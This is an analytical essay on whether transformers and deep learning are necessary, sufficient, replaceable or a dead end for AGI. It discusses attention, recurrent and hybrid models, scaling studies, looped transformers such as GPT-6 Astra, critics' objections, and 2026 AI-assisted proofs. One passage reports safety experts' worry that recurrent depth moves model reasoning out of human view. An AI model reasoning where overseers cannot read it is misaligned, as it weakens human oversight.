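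Each claim needs different evidence. A single AGI built without transformers would refute the claim that they are necessary. Until someone builds one, researchers can only test substitutes on tasks short of AGI, such as predicting text. A substitute that matches transformers on these tasks makes it less likely that they are necessary, but a poor result proves little, because researchers may have tuned the substitute poorly or tried it only at small scale. The same comparisons show whether a component is replaceable, so that claim is the easiest to check. Sufficiency is much harder to check, because it requires successful forecasts of what a system will be able to do.

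To show that a component is a dead end, a critic has to find a failure that persists as developers add computing power and data and attempt repairs, and then trace the failure to that component. One disappointing model is not enough. After OpenAI launched GPT-5 in 2025, *Shots on Goal*, fchaubard's survey of proposed routes to AGI, declared scaling up transformers dead, partly because the largest models did so badly on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. About a year later, GPT-6 Astra, which still appears to be a transformer, solved most of the newer ARC-AGI-3.

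Transformers could be very profitable in office work and still be a dead end for anyone who wanted to build a system that forms its own concepts. Airlines made money from propeller aircraft for decades, but no improvement to the propeller would have taken one into orbit, where there is no air to push against.

### How attention works

A transformer turns each token of a text into a vector, a list of thousands of numbers. Attention lets the vector at one position take in information from earlier positions. Each attention layer multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices to get three new vectors, called the *query*, *key* and *value*. The query encodes what information would be useful at that token's position, the key encodes what kind of information the position can supply, and the value is the information itself.

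The network then compares the query at position i with the key at each position j up to and including i. It multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results, which gives a high score when they point in similar directions. It divides the score by the square root of the vectors' length, d, to keep the scores in a manageable range, and converts all the scores into weights that add up to one:

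weight(i, j) = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

The output at position i is the weighted average of the values. In the sentence "the vase fell off the shelf and it broke", suppose the scores at "it" are 3 for "vase", 1 for "shelf" and 0 for "fell". If we ignore the other words, the weights are about 84%, 11% and 4%. The vector for "it" now mostly carries information about the vase, and later layers can use that to predict "broke".

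A layer does this several times in parallel with different matrices, so one set can track grammar while another tracks meaning. A small network then processes each position separately. Leading models repeat the whole procedure in around 100 layers, according to Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Specter Of Neuralese*.

This design has a large advantage in training because the network can work on every position of a text at once. No position depends on the finished result of the one before it, and AI chips are good at doing many calculations at once. But long texts require a lot of computation and memory. The model compares every token with every earlier one, so a text twice as long takes about four times as many comparisons, and the model has to keep all the earlier keys and values in memory while it writes.

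### Networks that keep a running summary

A recurrent neural network reads one token at a time and keeps a fixed-size summary, its *state*, which it updates at each step. The amount of computation per token never grows, but later steps can use only what the state has retained. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), invented in the 1990s, added learned gates that control what the state keeps and drops. It was the usual choice for language before transformers.

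In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs on the same data, with texts of up to 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs predicted early tokens as well as the transformers did, but were worse at predicting later ones. This suggests that LSTMs fall behind because they compress the preceding text into a fixed-size summary, which should hurt their predictions most late in a text.

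Researchers have since rebuilt recurrent networks to remove some of their handicaps. *State-space models* such as Mamba update the state in simple linear steps:

new state = A × old state + B × token

A and B are learned and can depend on the token. Because the steps are linear, a chip can combine many of them at once during training instead of working through the text in order, as an LSTM must. *Linear attention*, a close relative, keeps the queries, keys and values of ordinary attention but accumulates the keys and values in a single matrix that later queries read. In one version, Gated DeltaNet, the network first erases what the matrix holds under a similar key, so that old information does not interfere with the new.

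None of this removes the limit on size. Suppose a user gives a model a long telephone directory and then asks for one number. A model with ordinary attention can look it up. A recurrent model can answer only if its state already held that number when the question arrived, and no fixed-size state can hold every number in a long enough directory.

Developers have dealt with this by building hybrids, and *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) describes several. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models have three Gated DeltaNet layers for every full-attention layer, so 15 of the 60 layers in the largest listed version use full attention. The 56-billion-parameter Nemotron-H has 10 full-attention layers and 54 Mamba layers. An experiment in *Gated DeltaNet-2* (2026) compared three kinds of recurrent layer in models of 31.6 billion parameters, but even these models all kept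 the same few full-attention layers.

The two kinds of layer seem to do different jobs. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) traces how hybrids retrieve information and finds that the linear layers help build the query, while full attention does the lookup. So developers can replace most attention layers, but they have kept a few because a fixed state is bad at lookup. They may also be cautious, since a company paying for an expensive model has little reason to remove the last few attention layers when the model already works.

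### How the alternatives scale

A substitute for the transformer that matches it at small size may fall behind as models grow. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how much computing power better methods had saved in training a language model. They compared a modern transformer with an LSTM of the kind researchers used before 2017, and with a "retro" transformer without four later improvements.

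Gundlach and colleagues found that the later improvements helped by about the same factor at every model size they tested, while the switch from LSTM to transformer helped more as models grew. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach a modest level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. They extended the curves to the scale of large models in 2023 and estimated a factor of 352. They attributed a further factor of 3.7 to dividing computing power better between model size and data, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended in 2022, and 2.6 to everything else they could account for. Together, these factors multiply to make training about 3,360 times more efficient. On a logarithmic scale, where each doubling counts the same, the move to transformers accounts for 72% of the gain.

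These figures depend on a long extrapolation, because none of the models in the experiments had more than 30 million parameters. A small error in the slope of the LSTM's curve would greatly change the factor of 352. Hardly anyone has worked out how best to train large LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. The 72% also covers only the gains that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. An earlier study estimated a total gain of 22,000-fold, more than six times what they reconstructed, and better data may explain part of the difference.

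A redesigned LSTM does much better. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) used 672 training runs, with models of 80 million to 7 billion parameters, to compare transformers modelled on Meta's Llama 2 with xLSTM, a recurrent design whose computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text. For the same computing power, xLSTM had the lower loss throughout. Beck and colleagues suggest this is because recurrent steps need less computation than attention, so the same computing power can train a larger model. At their best sizes, the two designs had nearly the same loss for a given number of parameters.

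Beck and colleagues were testing their own design, and one of them, Sepp Hochreiter, co-invented the LSTM. They also measured average loss, which can hide a weakness at looking up details from much earlier in the text. Still, their result fits with that of Gundlach and colleagues, who used the pre-transformer LSTM. In 2017 the transformer was far better than the available alternatives, but researchers who had seen what it could do later got much of the same benefit from a different design.

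Gundlach and colleagues also conclude that if a proposed successor's advantage grows with scale, it can look unremarkable in a small experiment, or even worse than the method it would replace. Researchers without large budgets may therefore already have tried and discarded a method better than the transformer.

### Recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra uses "recurrent depth". *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) says the report alarmed some safety experts because they feared that more of the model's reasoning would take place where nobody can read it. The technique is a modified transformer, although its name suggests a return to recurrent networks. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, explains that a recurrent network carries its state from one token to the next. A transformer with recurrent depth,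 also called a looped transformer, passes each token's vectors through the same layers more than once and still uses attention to carry information between tokens.

In Alexander's example, a network has four layers and runs the middle two three times, so each token gets eight layers of processing from four layers' worth of weights. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small public model that Raschka describes, runs a stack of 22 layers twice. Looping reduces the memory needed to store weights, but it saves almost no computation, since each pass takes as much as running the same number of new layers.

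OpenAI has not confirmed that Astra is looped. Pachocki said only that its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which would also be true if OpenAI had added ordinary layers instead. Raschka thinks looping is likely but credits most of Astra's ability to better training and data.

Whether looping is worth its cost depends on what one holds fixed. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, fitted a scaling law to 116 training runs in which every model did the same number of layer computations per token. They divided a model's parameters into those it uses once and those in the loop, and counted a loop run r times as follows:

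effective parameters = N_once + r^0.46 × N_loop

An exponent of 1 would mean that rerunning old layers helps as much as adding new ones, and 0 would mean that it doesn't help at all. At 0.46, running a loop four times takes four times as much compute but has the same effect as giving the loop only 1.9 times as many parameters. A looped model with 410 million parameters did about as well as an ordinary one with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as an ordinary one with a billion.

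The looped models in those experiments had fewer parameters than the ordinary ones, so they had less room to store knowledge. *SMELT* (2026), by researchers at Tsinghua University, ByteDance and elsewhere, removes that difference with *mixture-of-experts* models, which contain many small sub-networks and use only a few of them for each token. The researchers ran the middle half of the layers twice, made the layers narrower to offset the extra computation, and added experts to keep the total number of parameters about the same. With computing power, parameters and memory all matched, looping reduced the computing power needed to reach a given loss by 7% to 18%.

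The extra passes seem to help most with problems that take several steps. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained a 3.5-billion-parameter model that could loop a variable number of times while answering. By Raschka's account, its score on a test of everyday common sense stopped improving after about eight loops, but its mathematics and programming scores kept rising. These useful gains came from rearranging a transformer and are not evidence that developers have had to abandon it.

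### What the critics object to

Four prominent critics doubt that LLMs will lead to AGI, each for a different reason. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, objects to training models to predict words. He argues that people learn most of what they know about the physical world by watching and acting in it, and that text records only a little of this knowledge. A model could learn from video instead, but it can't predict every pixel of what comes next, because details such as the movement of each leaf on a tree are unpredictable. His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* proposes that the model predict an abstract representation of the scene, which can omit such details.

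He calls this a joint-embedding predictive architecture. During training, researchers hide parts of an image or video. One network, the context encoder, turns the visible parts into vectors. A second, the target encoder, processes the whole scene and produces vectors for the hidden parts. A third, the predictor, predicts those vectors from the visible ones, and training adjusts the predictor and the context encoder to make the predictions more accurate. If both encoders produced the same vector for everything, every prediction could be perfect without the networks learning anything useful. To discourage this, researchers commonly make the target encoder a slowly updated average of the context encoder instead of training it directly.

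In June 2025 Meta, where LeCun then worked, released V-JEPA 2, which it had trained this way on more than a million hours of video. After further training on less than 62 hours of robot recordings, the system could plan how a robot arm should pick up and place objects in laboratories it had never seen. It predicted the result of each possible movement and chose the movement whose result came closest to a picture of the goal. This is good evidence that the method learns something useful about the physical world from little robot data. V-JEPA 2 is still far from general ability, and as fchaubard notes, direct comparisons with the leading LLMs are still at an early stage.

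Later evidence has weakened some of LeCun's arguments against LLMs. In January 2022 he said on Lex Fridman's podcast that even a far larger successor to GPT-3 would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots were answering such questions within about a year, though LeCun can fairly reply that talking about a table is different from knowing how to move one. He has also argued that an LLM's errors accumulate. If each token has a 1% chance of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, a 500-token answer has less than a 1% chance of being right. This assumes that models cannot recover from mistakes, but reasoning models often notice an error and go back, and the best of them now complete tasks that take people days.

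François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, objects to how people measure progress. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he distinguished skill at a task from intelligence, which he defined as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and the amount of practice it had. A student who learns a game in ten rounds is more intelligent in this sense than one who needs ten million rounds to play equally well. A company can therefore produce skill by using enough training data, and high scores on familiar tasks do not show that a model could cope with an unfamiliar one. Chollet favours systems that write a small program for each new problem, with a neural network suggesting which programs to try.

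In June 2024 François Chollet told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years, because LLMs had drawn attention from other research and the leading laboratories had stopped publishing. Afifi-Sabet (2026) repeated the remark this October in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*. By then it needed more qualification than when he made it. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on the original ARC-AGI puzzles within the official spending limit, and Chollet himself called it a real advance in adapting to new tasks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model has nearly solved ARC-AGI-3 too, though that claim relies on the higher of its two scores.

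These results don't refute Chollet's definition, since none of them shows that a model learns from as little practice as a person. His claim about a lost decade holds up less well, because reasoning models came directly out of the research he thought a distraction and soon did well on the test he had designed to expose that research's limits. He could answer that a model that tries many chains of reasoning is already close to the program search he recommends, but developers would still have got there by extending LLMs.

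Gary Marcus thinks the problem is neural networks themselves, or at least networks used alone. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he described a simple network trained to copy even binary numbers, which end in 0. When he gave it an odd number, its output still ended in 0. A person would have grasped the rule "copy whatever you see", whose variable can stand for anything, but the network had learned only the cases it was shown. Marcus concludes that AI needs to combine networks with symbols like those in algebra and computer programs, so that a rule holds for every case.

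Gary Marcus published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Transformers copy unfamiliar strings easily, so his original example of what neural networks can't do doesn't apply to them. The evidence is mixed on his larger claim that deep learning needs to be combined with symbolic methods. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which pairs a language model with a program that checks formal proofs, helped solve enough problems to reach silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard by writing proofs in ordinary language.

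Marcus also argues that he is supported by LLMs now getting better results when they write and run programs. He has a point, because a program is a set of symbolic rules. But if giving an LLM access to a programming language is enough to combine neural networks with symbolic rules, then developers already had the part that was missing. His objection is a problem for present methods only if rules and variables have to be part of how the network itself learns.

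Richard Sutton, whose *Bitter Lesson* others cite in favour of scaling, told Patel in September 2025 that he considers LLMs a dead end. He argues that an LLM learns what a person would say in a given situation, not what would happen if it acted. It has no goal in the outside world by which to judge whether it was right, and it stops learning after release. Sutton wants AI systems to learn as animals do, continually and from the results of their actions, with no separate training period.

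Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks partly answers this, because a model that tries to fix a program and gets feedback on whether it runs learns from the result of its own action. *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, which Sutton wrote with David Silver in 2025, even gives AlphaProof as an early example, though AlphaProof started from human proofs. But this training happens mostly before release and works best where a computer can score the answer. fchaubard points out difficulties with Sutton's own approach too. A system can hardly tell which actions helped earn a reward that comes much later, and skills learned in simulation often fail in the real world.

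Sutton's collaborators have found a weakness in deep learning generally, not only in LLMs. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues trained networks on a long series of tasks and found that standard deep learning gradually lost the ability to learn new ones. When they continually reset a small fraction of the least-used units to random values, the networks went on learning. These networks were small compared with an LLM, so it remains to be seen whether the same method would keep a leading model learning for years.

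### How far back the branch would have to be

If the critics are right that AGI needs a new approach, it still matters how much of the current approach the new one would keep. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Alexander arranges AI methods like a family tree, running from the neural networks of the 1950s through multi-layer networks in 1967, modern deep learning around 2010, transformers and LLMs in 2017, and chatbots trained on human preferences in 2022 to reasoning models in 2024. Two of today's chatbots have a recent common ancestor. The common ancestor of AGI and today's LLMs would be further back, and how far back determines how much of the current approach AGI would keep.

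Alexander thinks AGI will very probably be developed from neural networks, because the brain is one, and probably from deep learning, which seems to him a reasonable way to imitate the brain's learning on a computer. He thinks LeCun would build on deep learning but not on LLMs, while Marcus would add something from outside deep learning.

The tree puts transformers and LLMs at the same point, which makes LeCun's branch appear to split off earlier than it does. V-JEPA 2 uses transformers to process video. LeCun would change what the network predicts and what data it learns from, but could leave attention as it is. Chollet's program search could also use a transformer to suggest programs. Sutton would change when a system learns and what it learns from, and the repair by Dohare and colleagues leaves most of deep learning in place. Marcus's branch is the oldest, but even he would add symbols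 to neural networks rather than discard the networks. A family tree can't properly show that methods from distant branches can be combined.

The comparison with the brain supports a weaker conclusion than Alexander draws, because nobody knows the rule by which the brain's connections change. Deep learning usually calculates how much each weight contributed to an error by working backwards through all the layers, and neuroscientists doubt the brain does anything so direct. If the difference matters, the branch would lie between neural networks and deep learning, earlier than LeCun, Chollet or Sutton proposes.

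Alexander also argues that a late start would not hold a successor back for long, because the laboratories have the chips to train a promising new method at full scale as soon as they choose to. They have little reason to do so while LLMs keep improving, but if progress stopped, they would spend a few months trying existing proposals until one worked. This is plausible for a successor that keeps most of the present software and data. However, Gundlach and colleagues give a reason to doubt that a few months would be enough. If the best proposal looks worse than a transformer until someone spends a fortune on it, a laboratory testing many candidates cheaply may reject it.

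### The verdict on transformers

Transformers are probably not necessary. Recurrent networks have matched them on loss at sizes up to 7 billion parameters, and much larger hybrid models use a quarter or less of the usual attention layers. A model may need to look up earlier information exactly, which would explain why developers keep those few layers. But it could perhaps do without even these if it used an ordinary program to search stored notes.

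It is still an open question whether transformers, combined with everything else developers have, are sufficient for AGI. Experiments with different architectures provide little evidence on this because they mostly compare loss.

The best-supported claim is that transformers are useful but replaceable. Gundlach's results show how useful they were compared with the LSTM, and the hybrid models show that developers can already replace most of a transformer's attention layers. So far, the replacements have mainly saved computing power and memory. A researcher who finds a more efficient substitute for attention has therefore probably not found an idea that AGI requires, although her method could still bring AGI closer by making large models affordable.

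There is little evidence that transformers are a dead end. LeCun and Sutton give reasons to doubt word prediction and fixed weights, but a transformer can be trained in other ways. The case against transformers would be stronger if another kind of network, given the same data and training, learned to do something that transformers of every size that labs can afford to train had failed to learn.

### The verdict on deep learning

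It is harder to say whether deep learning is necessary, because there is no alternative of comparable size to test it against. Geoffrey Hinton's Forward-Forward method, from 2022, gives each layer its own goal instead of sending errors back through the whole network. fchaubard judges it too early to say whether the method can equal standard training, and it is still a form of deep learning because it trains a network of many layers. The first AGI will very likely use deep learning, since that is where the money and skill are and most critics would keep it. This is a prediction about what people will build, and some other method might also have worked.

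The brain is some evidence that deep learning is sufficient, but only to the extent that deep learning resembles the way we learn. One known difference is that deep learning, at least in its standard form, loses plasticity. Researchers have a fix that takes little compute, but they have not yet shown that it works at scale.

Nobody has shown that deep learning is replaceable. Researchers spent decades applying symbolic methods to vision and language, and those methods performed far worse than deep learning does. Today symbolic methods work best alongside a neural network, as in AlphaProof.

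Deep learning would be a dead end only if it had a limit that applied whatever the network's design and whatever it was trained to predict, which means the limit would have to apply to LeCun's approach as well as to LLMs. Such a limit is most likely to appear in learning continually from small amounts of experience. If networks trained by gradual adjustment kept failing at that after serious attempts to fix the problem, researchers would have good reason to look for a method further back on Alexander's tree.

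## Testing the claim that ideas are still missing

A *missing idea* is one that nobody has had yet and that every workable recipe for AGI within reach needs. Someone can expect AGI to use deep learning, and perhaps even transformers, and still think an idea is missing. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Steven Byrnes both believe at least one is. Benson-Tilsen thinks a mind depends on many deep ideas, of which people have found only a few. Byrnes thinks the brain runs on a single, fairly simple learning algorithm that neuroscientists haven't yet worked out.

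### Four premises about minds

Benson-Tilsen set out his argument in 2025 in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, his written debate with Abram Demski. The argument has four premises: a strong mind needs many algorithmic ideas, evolution found them through a very rich search, people know few of them, and the performance of LLMs is weak evidence that developers have found the rest.

He uses "idea" to mean something on the scale of gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a network's weights. He thinks minds need many such ideas because complicated things rarely work by accident. For example, a pile of steel doesn't happen to be a bridge, and a vat of amino acids doesn't come alive. Demski accepts that a strong mind needs several ideas but expects them to be easier to find.

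Evolution's search was rich because it tested whole organisms. A genetic change that made a brain slightly better over 20 years could spread, whether it affected thoughts lasting half a second or projects lasting five years. Deep learning mostly rewards success on short tasks with clear results, and researchers choose their methods largely based on small training runs. Benson-Tilsen therefore expects AI systems to be lopsided, which fits their weak results in 2026 on research tasks that call for judgement. But evolution is weak evidence of how many ideas a designer would need, because it has no foresight and Benson-Tilsen himself expects people to reach AGI about a million times faster than it did.

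The claim that people have few of the ideas AGI requires is the hardest to test, because nobody has a list of those ideas. Benson-Tilsen admits in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* that he has "almost no idea about how much more understanding is needed".

That leaves the premise about LLMs. If a person talks fluently about category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics, listeners can infer that she would recognise the same structures in a new setting and could work out what follows from changing a definition. Benson-Tilsen thinks this inference fails for LLMs because developers train them on tasks that are short, easy to score and rich in examples. He argues that people were right to be impressed by chatbots, but should also have concluded that fluent conversation takes less general intelligence than they had assumed. He said LLMs did badly on truly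 new problems, needed far more data than people do, and failed to do many things that a person with the same knowledge could do.

These premises show only that nobody has good reason to think we already have all the ideas, which is weaker than showing that one is missing. Demski objects that the same reasoning would once have implied that bridges were far off, even though people who want a bridge are much more likely to get one than a pile of steel is to form one. Benson-Tilsen agrees, but replies that predicting when the first bridge will be built requires some knowledge of which problems remain.

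### Why removing obstacles may not be enough

Benson-Tilsen uses the bridge example to argue against people who expect AGI because nothing seems to block it. Some of them argue instead that with so many researchers competing, someone will solve whatever remains. He grants that this may happen but calls it an accounting mistake to count a future discovery among the ideas people already have.

Others name a single missing part, such as memory, continual learning or self-play, and expect AGI once someone supplies it. In self-play, a system improves by competing against copies of itself, so it always has an opponent, and its opponents improve as it does. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess and Go this way. Evolution also worked partly through competition among similar creatures, but Benson-Tilsen argues that this doesn't mean developers already have the method that produced human intelligence,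 because the self-play of evolution, or of children inventing games together, has a much richer structure than two copies of a program playing a board game. Calling them all "self-play" leaves out most of what makes the children's games useful.

This is a fair warning. If a researcher finds a way for a language model to keep learning after training, calling the method "continual learning" doesn't mean that it does everything a person does when learning on the job. But a limited version of an idea may be enough when developers combine it with others. AlphaZero's self-play was far more limited than children's play, and it still produced better Go than any human had played. Benson-Tilsen gives no way to tell beforehand how complete a version of an idea AGI would need.

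### Demski's replies

Demski expected fast progress mainly because developers find another approach when one stops producing gains, and they had changed their methods twice in about two years. This is good evidence that AI companies are not stuck, but it addresses whether developers will soon find new ideas rather than whether existing ideas are enough. If building AGI requires another change as large as reasoning training, Benson-Tilsen was right that something was missing in 2025, even if developers find it within a year.

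His point about retrying changes the question similarly. Another participant had compared fixing LLMs to whack-a-mole, with new faults constantly appearing, and argued that developers would need a general understanding of intelligence to get ahead of them. Demski answered that a safety researcher may lose everything through one failure, while a capability researcher can keep trying. That answers the demand for a general understanding, but it doesn't show that the fixes use ideas people already have. Retrying also works best when each failure suggests what to change.

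Demski answers the argument more directly by suggesting that the necessary ideas may already exist, scattered through the research literature. A professor's design for a thinking machine can take several generations of graduate students 30 years to build, so most designs never get a proper test. If AI systems cut that to a few weeks, people could try every neglected proposal and combine the good ones. AGI would then need no new ideas, though nobody today can say which old ones matter. Benson-Tilsen agrees that AI will speed up research but doubts that it will more than double the pace of the work that leads to AGI. The ideas he has in mind come from long struggle, and most researchers never have one.

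Demski also responds to the objection that LLMs need too much data. The BabyLM Challenge is a competition to train language models on at most 100 million words, about as many as a child encounters, whereas GPT-2 learned from billions. Competitors reached roughly GPT-2's level by making modest changes to the transformer and training on the same text repeatedly. Demski had believed that transformers could not represent human concepts and so had to memorise many cases where a person learns one rule. He says the BabyLM results should have been impossible if that were true.

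Benson-Tilsen replied that GPT-2 is far below the level of current models. Demski blamed the competitors' small budgets and thought a larger effort might match GPT-4. Benson-Tilsen predicted that an LLM trained on ten times as many books as a well-read person has finished by the age of 40 will not match the leading models of 2025. Testing this prediction could settle the matter. Someone who reads a book a week from the age of ten has read about 1,600 books by 40, or perhaps 150 million words. Ten times that is about a thousandth of the text on which DeepMind trained Chinchilla in 2022. The BabyLM models show that a transformer can learn a good deal of grammar from so little text, but not that it could also learn medicine or law.

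The two also disagreed about an experiment by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, who trained an LLM on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function and found that it could sometimes write the function's code. Demski took this as a small sign that LLMs can form concepts. Benson-Tilsen thought the model had only attached a new name to concepts it already had. Demski worried that critics might keep redefining creativity as whatever AI can't yet do, but by the end of the debate he was less confident that AGI would arrive by 2030.

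### What AI systems proved in 2026

In 2025 Demski and Benson-Tilsen agreed that LLMs did badly on truly new problems. Demski could use a chatbot as an excellent category theory textbook, but it made basic mistakes as soon as he asked about an idea of his own. When he asked for a proof of a new theorem, it usually assumed what it was supposed to prove. Since then, AI systems have made more progress in mathematics than either of them had described as likely.

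FrontierMath is a collection of very hard math problems from Epoch AI with answers that a computer can check. When Epoch released its hardest tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems and then solved the last one that no AI had solved. The answers are easy to verify because the problem writers already had them, but this also makes the scores stronger evidence of skill than of the ability to make discoveries.

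Open problems are a better test of discovery, though it can be hard to tell whether a problem is open. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the list of these problems, explained that the model had found published solutions he hadn't known about. By October 2026 the claims were much stronger. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes a wave of AI-assisted solutions to Erdős's problems, and on 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

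The most famous result followed on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with the company's model Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the important zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. The positions of these zeros determine how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, and Alpöge published no ordinary paper with it.

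A Lean proof can fail either because a step is wrong or because the code proves a different statement from the one people care about. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities ran the proof through several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved never to accept a false proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT also checked all 175,187 files, Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo repeated the checks, and none of the checks found an error.

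The statement matches the one in Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics in Lean. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had reported that formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* well over a year earlier, so Alpöge could not have quietly substituted an easier one. A proof that Anthropic released three days later has weaker support. It concerns VP and VNP, two classes of algebraic calculation that mathematicians had long believed to be different. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic acknowledges in its paper that only AI readers judged whether the Lean statements match the mathematical claims.

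The Riemann proof is therefore almost certainly correct, though few people, if any, understand all of it. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) notes that Alpöge himself does not yet follow every argument. Luke Sernau and collaborators have rewritten the proof in about 76,000 lines, which should make it easier to follow. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still lists the problem as unsolved. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

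Alpöge also had a large part in the work, choosing which approaches to explore while Claude proposed and developed arguments. According to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), they began in earnest on 6 October, tried several methods and made the decisive advance on 15 November by combining some of them. Claude supplied key ideas for this, and Alpöge wrote that Claude had "far outpaced" him near the end. In a news article reprinted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, Steven Strogatz of Cornell University compared them to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse.

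Most of what outsiders know about who did what comes from Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, the company that sells Claude. Anthropic reported in August that an earlier attempt by Claude had failed to resolve the hypothesis but had produced a new partial result about the zeros. Alpöge's guidance may explain why the later attempt succeeded, but a better model or more computing power could also explain it.

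People contributed in similar ways to other results that month. The physicist Nathaniel Craig gave GPT-6 Astra a strategy for defining the Standard Model, the theory of known particles, on a grid of points, and Astra did most of the detailed proof. Craig says the result is more an answer in principle than in practice. Another physicist used Astra to develop a quantum theory of gravity, but nobody has verified it and other physicists dispute it.

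### Whether this is the novelty the argument meant

In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao said that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis because solving them should take new mathematics or a new link between distant fields (quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). By that standard, Alpöge and Claude must have found something new, so the general claim that LLMs do badly on truly new problems no longer holds for mathematics, at least when an expert guides them.

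Benson-Tilsen's prediction in the debate was narrower. He said that in the next few years LLMs would probably not invent, on their own, many concepts that mathematicians find as interesting as the ones people invent. The Riemann proof doesn't refute that prediction, because Alpöge steered the work and the result is a single proof, which may not contain any new concepts.

Mathematicians are still working out whether the full proof of the Riemann hypothesis contains a new concept. Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford told Hindustan Times, in *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, that an earlier OpenAI proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis used many things that people had toyed with but never put together. His first impression was that the full proof worked quite differently. If mathematicians extract a new definition from it and start using that definition on other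 problems, Claude or Alpöge will have invented the kind of concept that Benson-Tilsen meant.

On one point, events have favoured Demski. He expected that models would eventually have to invent new abstractions while reasoning in order to get better at proving theorems, and he supposed that Benson-Tilsen expected them to improve mainly by memorising more proofs. Memorising can't explain a proof that nobody had written, although a model might find one by trying a vast number of combinations of known techniques.

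Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that the proof could be mathematics' "Move 37" moment. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played Move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and experts found it both brilliant and alien. In the 2025 debate, Benson-Tilsen said that an AI performance could be at most two of three things: interesting, superhuman, or general, meaning that it draws on an understanding that applies across fields. AlphaGo's play was interesting and superhuman, but AlphaGo could only play Go. The Riemann proof is also interesting and superhuman, and it breaks his rule only if the same understanding helps Claude with problems outside mathematics.

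Claude is much more general than AlphaGo, since it also writes software and discusses history. But its originality may depend on being able to check its work. In the same month, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, and nothing like Lean exists for judging whether a test is useful. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, expects the methods behind the proof to carry over to anything that people can definitely test, including improvements to AI (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). If he is right, missing ideas whose value an experiment can quickly show may soon be found.

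### Learning from little and continuing to learn

A model could prove great theorems and still learn much less efficiently than a person. The missing ideas might therefore include a way to learn from little data (*sample efficiency*) and a way to keep learning after training ends.

Remembering new facts is the easier part of continual learning, because a developer can let a model save notes and read them later. Benson-Tilsen argues that an LLM can combine its concepts in new ways but doesn't rebuild them when they fit a new situation badly, the way a student does when she learns that whales are not fish. He thinks this would remain true even if developers kept training the model in the usual way after release. Demski expects longer texts and better reasoning to make up for much of this limitation, because a model can develop an idea in writing without changing its weights.

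The Riemann work partly supports Demski. It produced more than 250,000 pages over about six weeks, far more than a model can read at once. If Claude's weights didn't change during that time, as is usual for a released model, the project relied on written work and Alpöge's memory of it to continue from one day to the next. Written notes may therefore be enough for long projects in mathematics, where each proved step stays proved. They may be less useful to a nurse or a manager, who learns many things that are hard to put into words.

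Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, gave the best-known recent statement that new research is needed. In November 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and that the field was now returning to research with much bigger computers. His main reason was that models generalise far worse than people. He compared a model to a student who excels at competitive programming after 10,000 hours of practice but has a less successful career than a student who did well after only 100 hours. Days later he added that scaling would keep bringing improvements but something important would still be missing.

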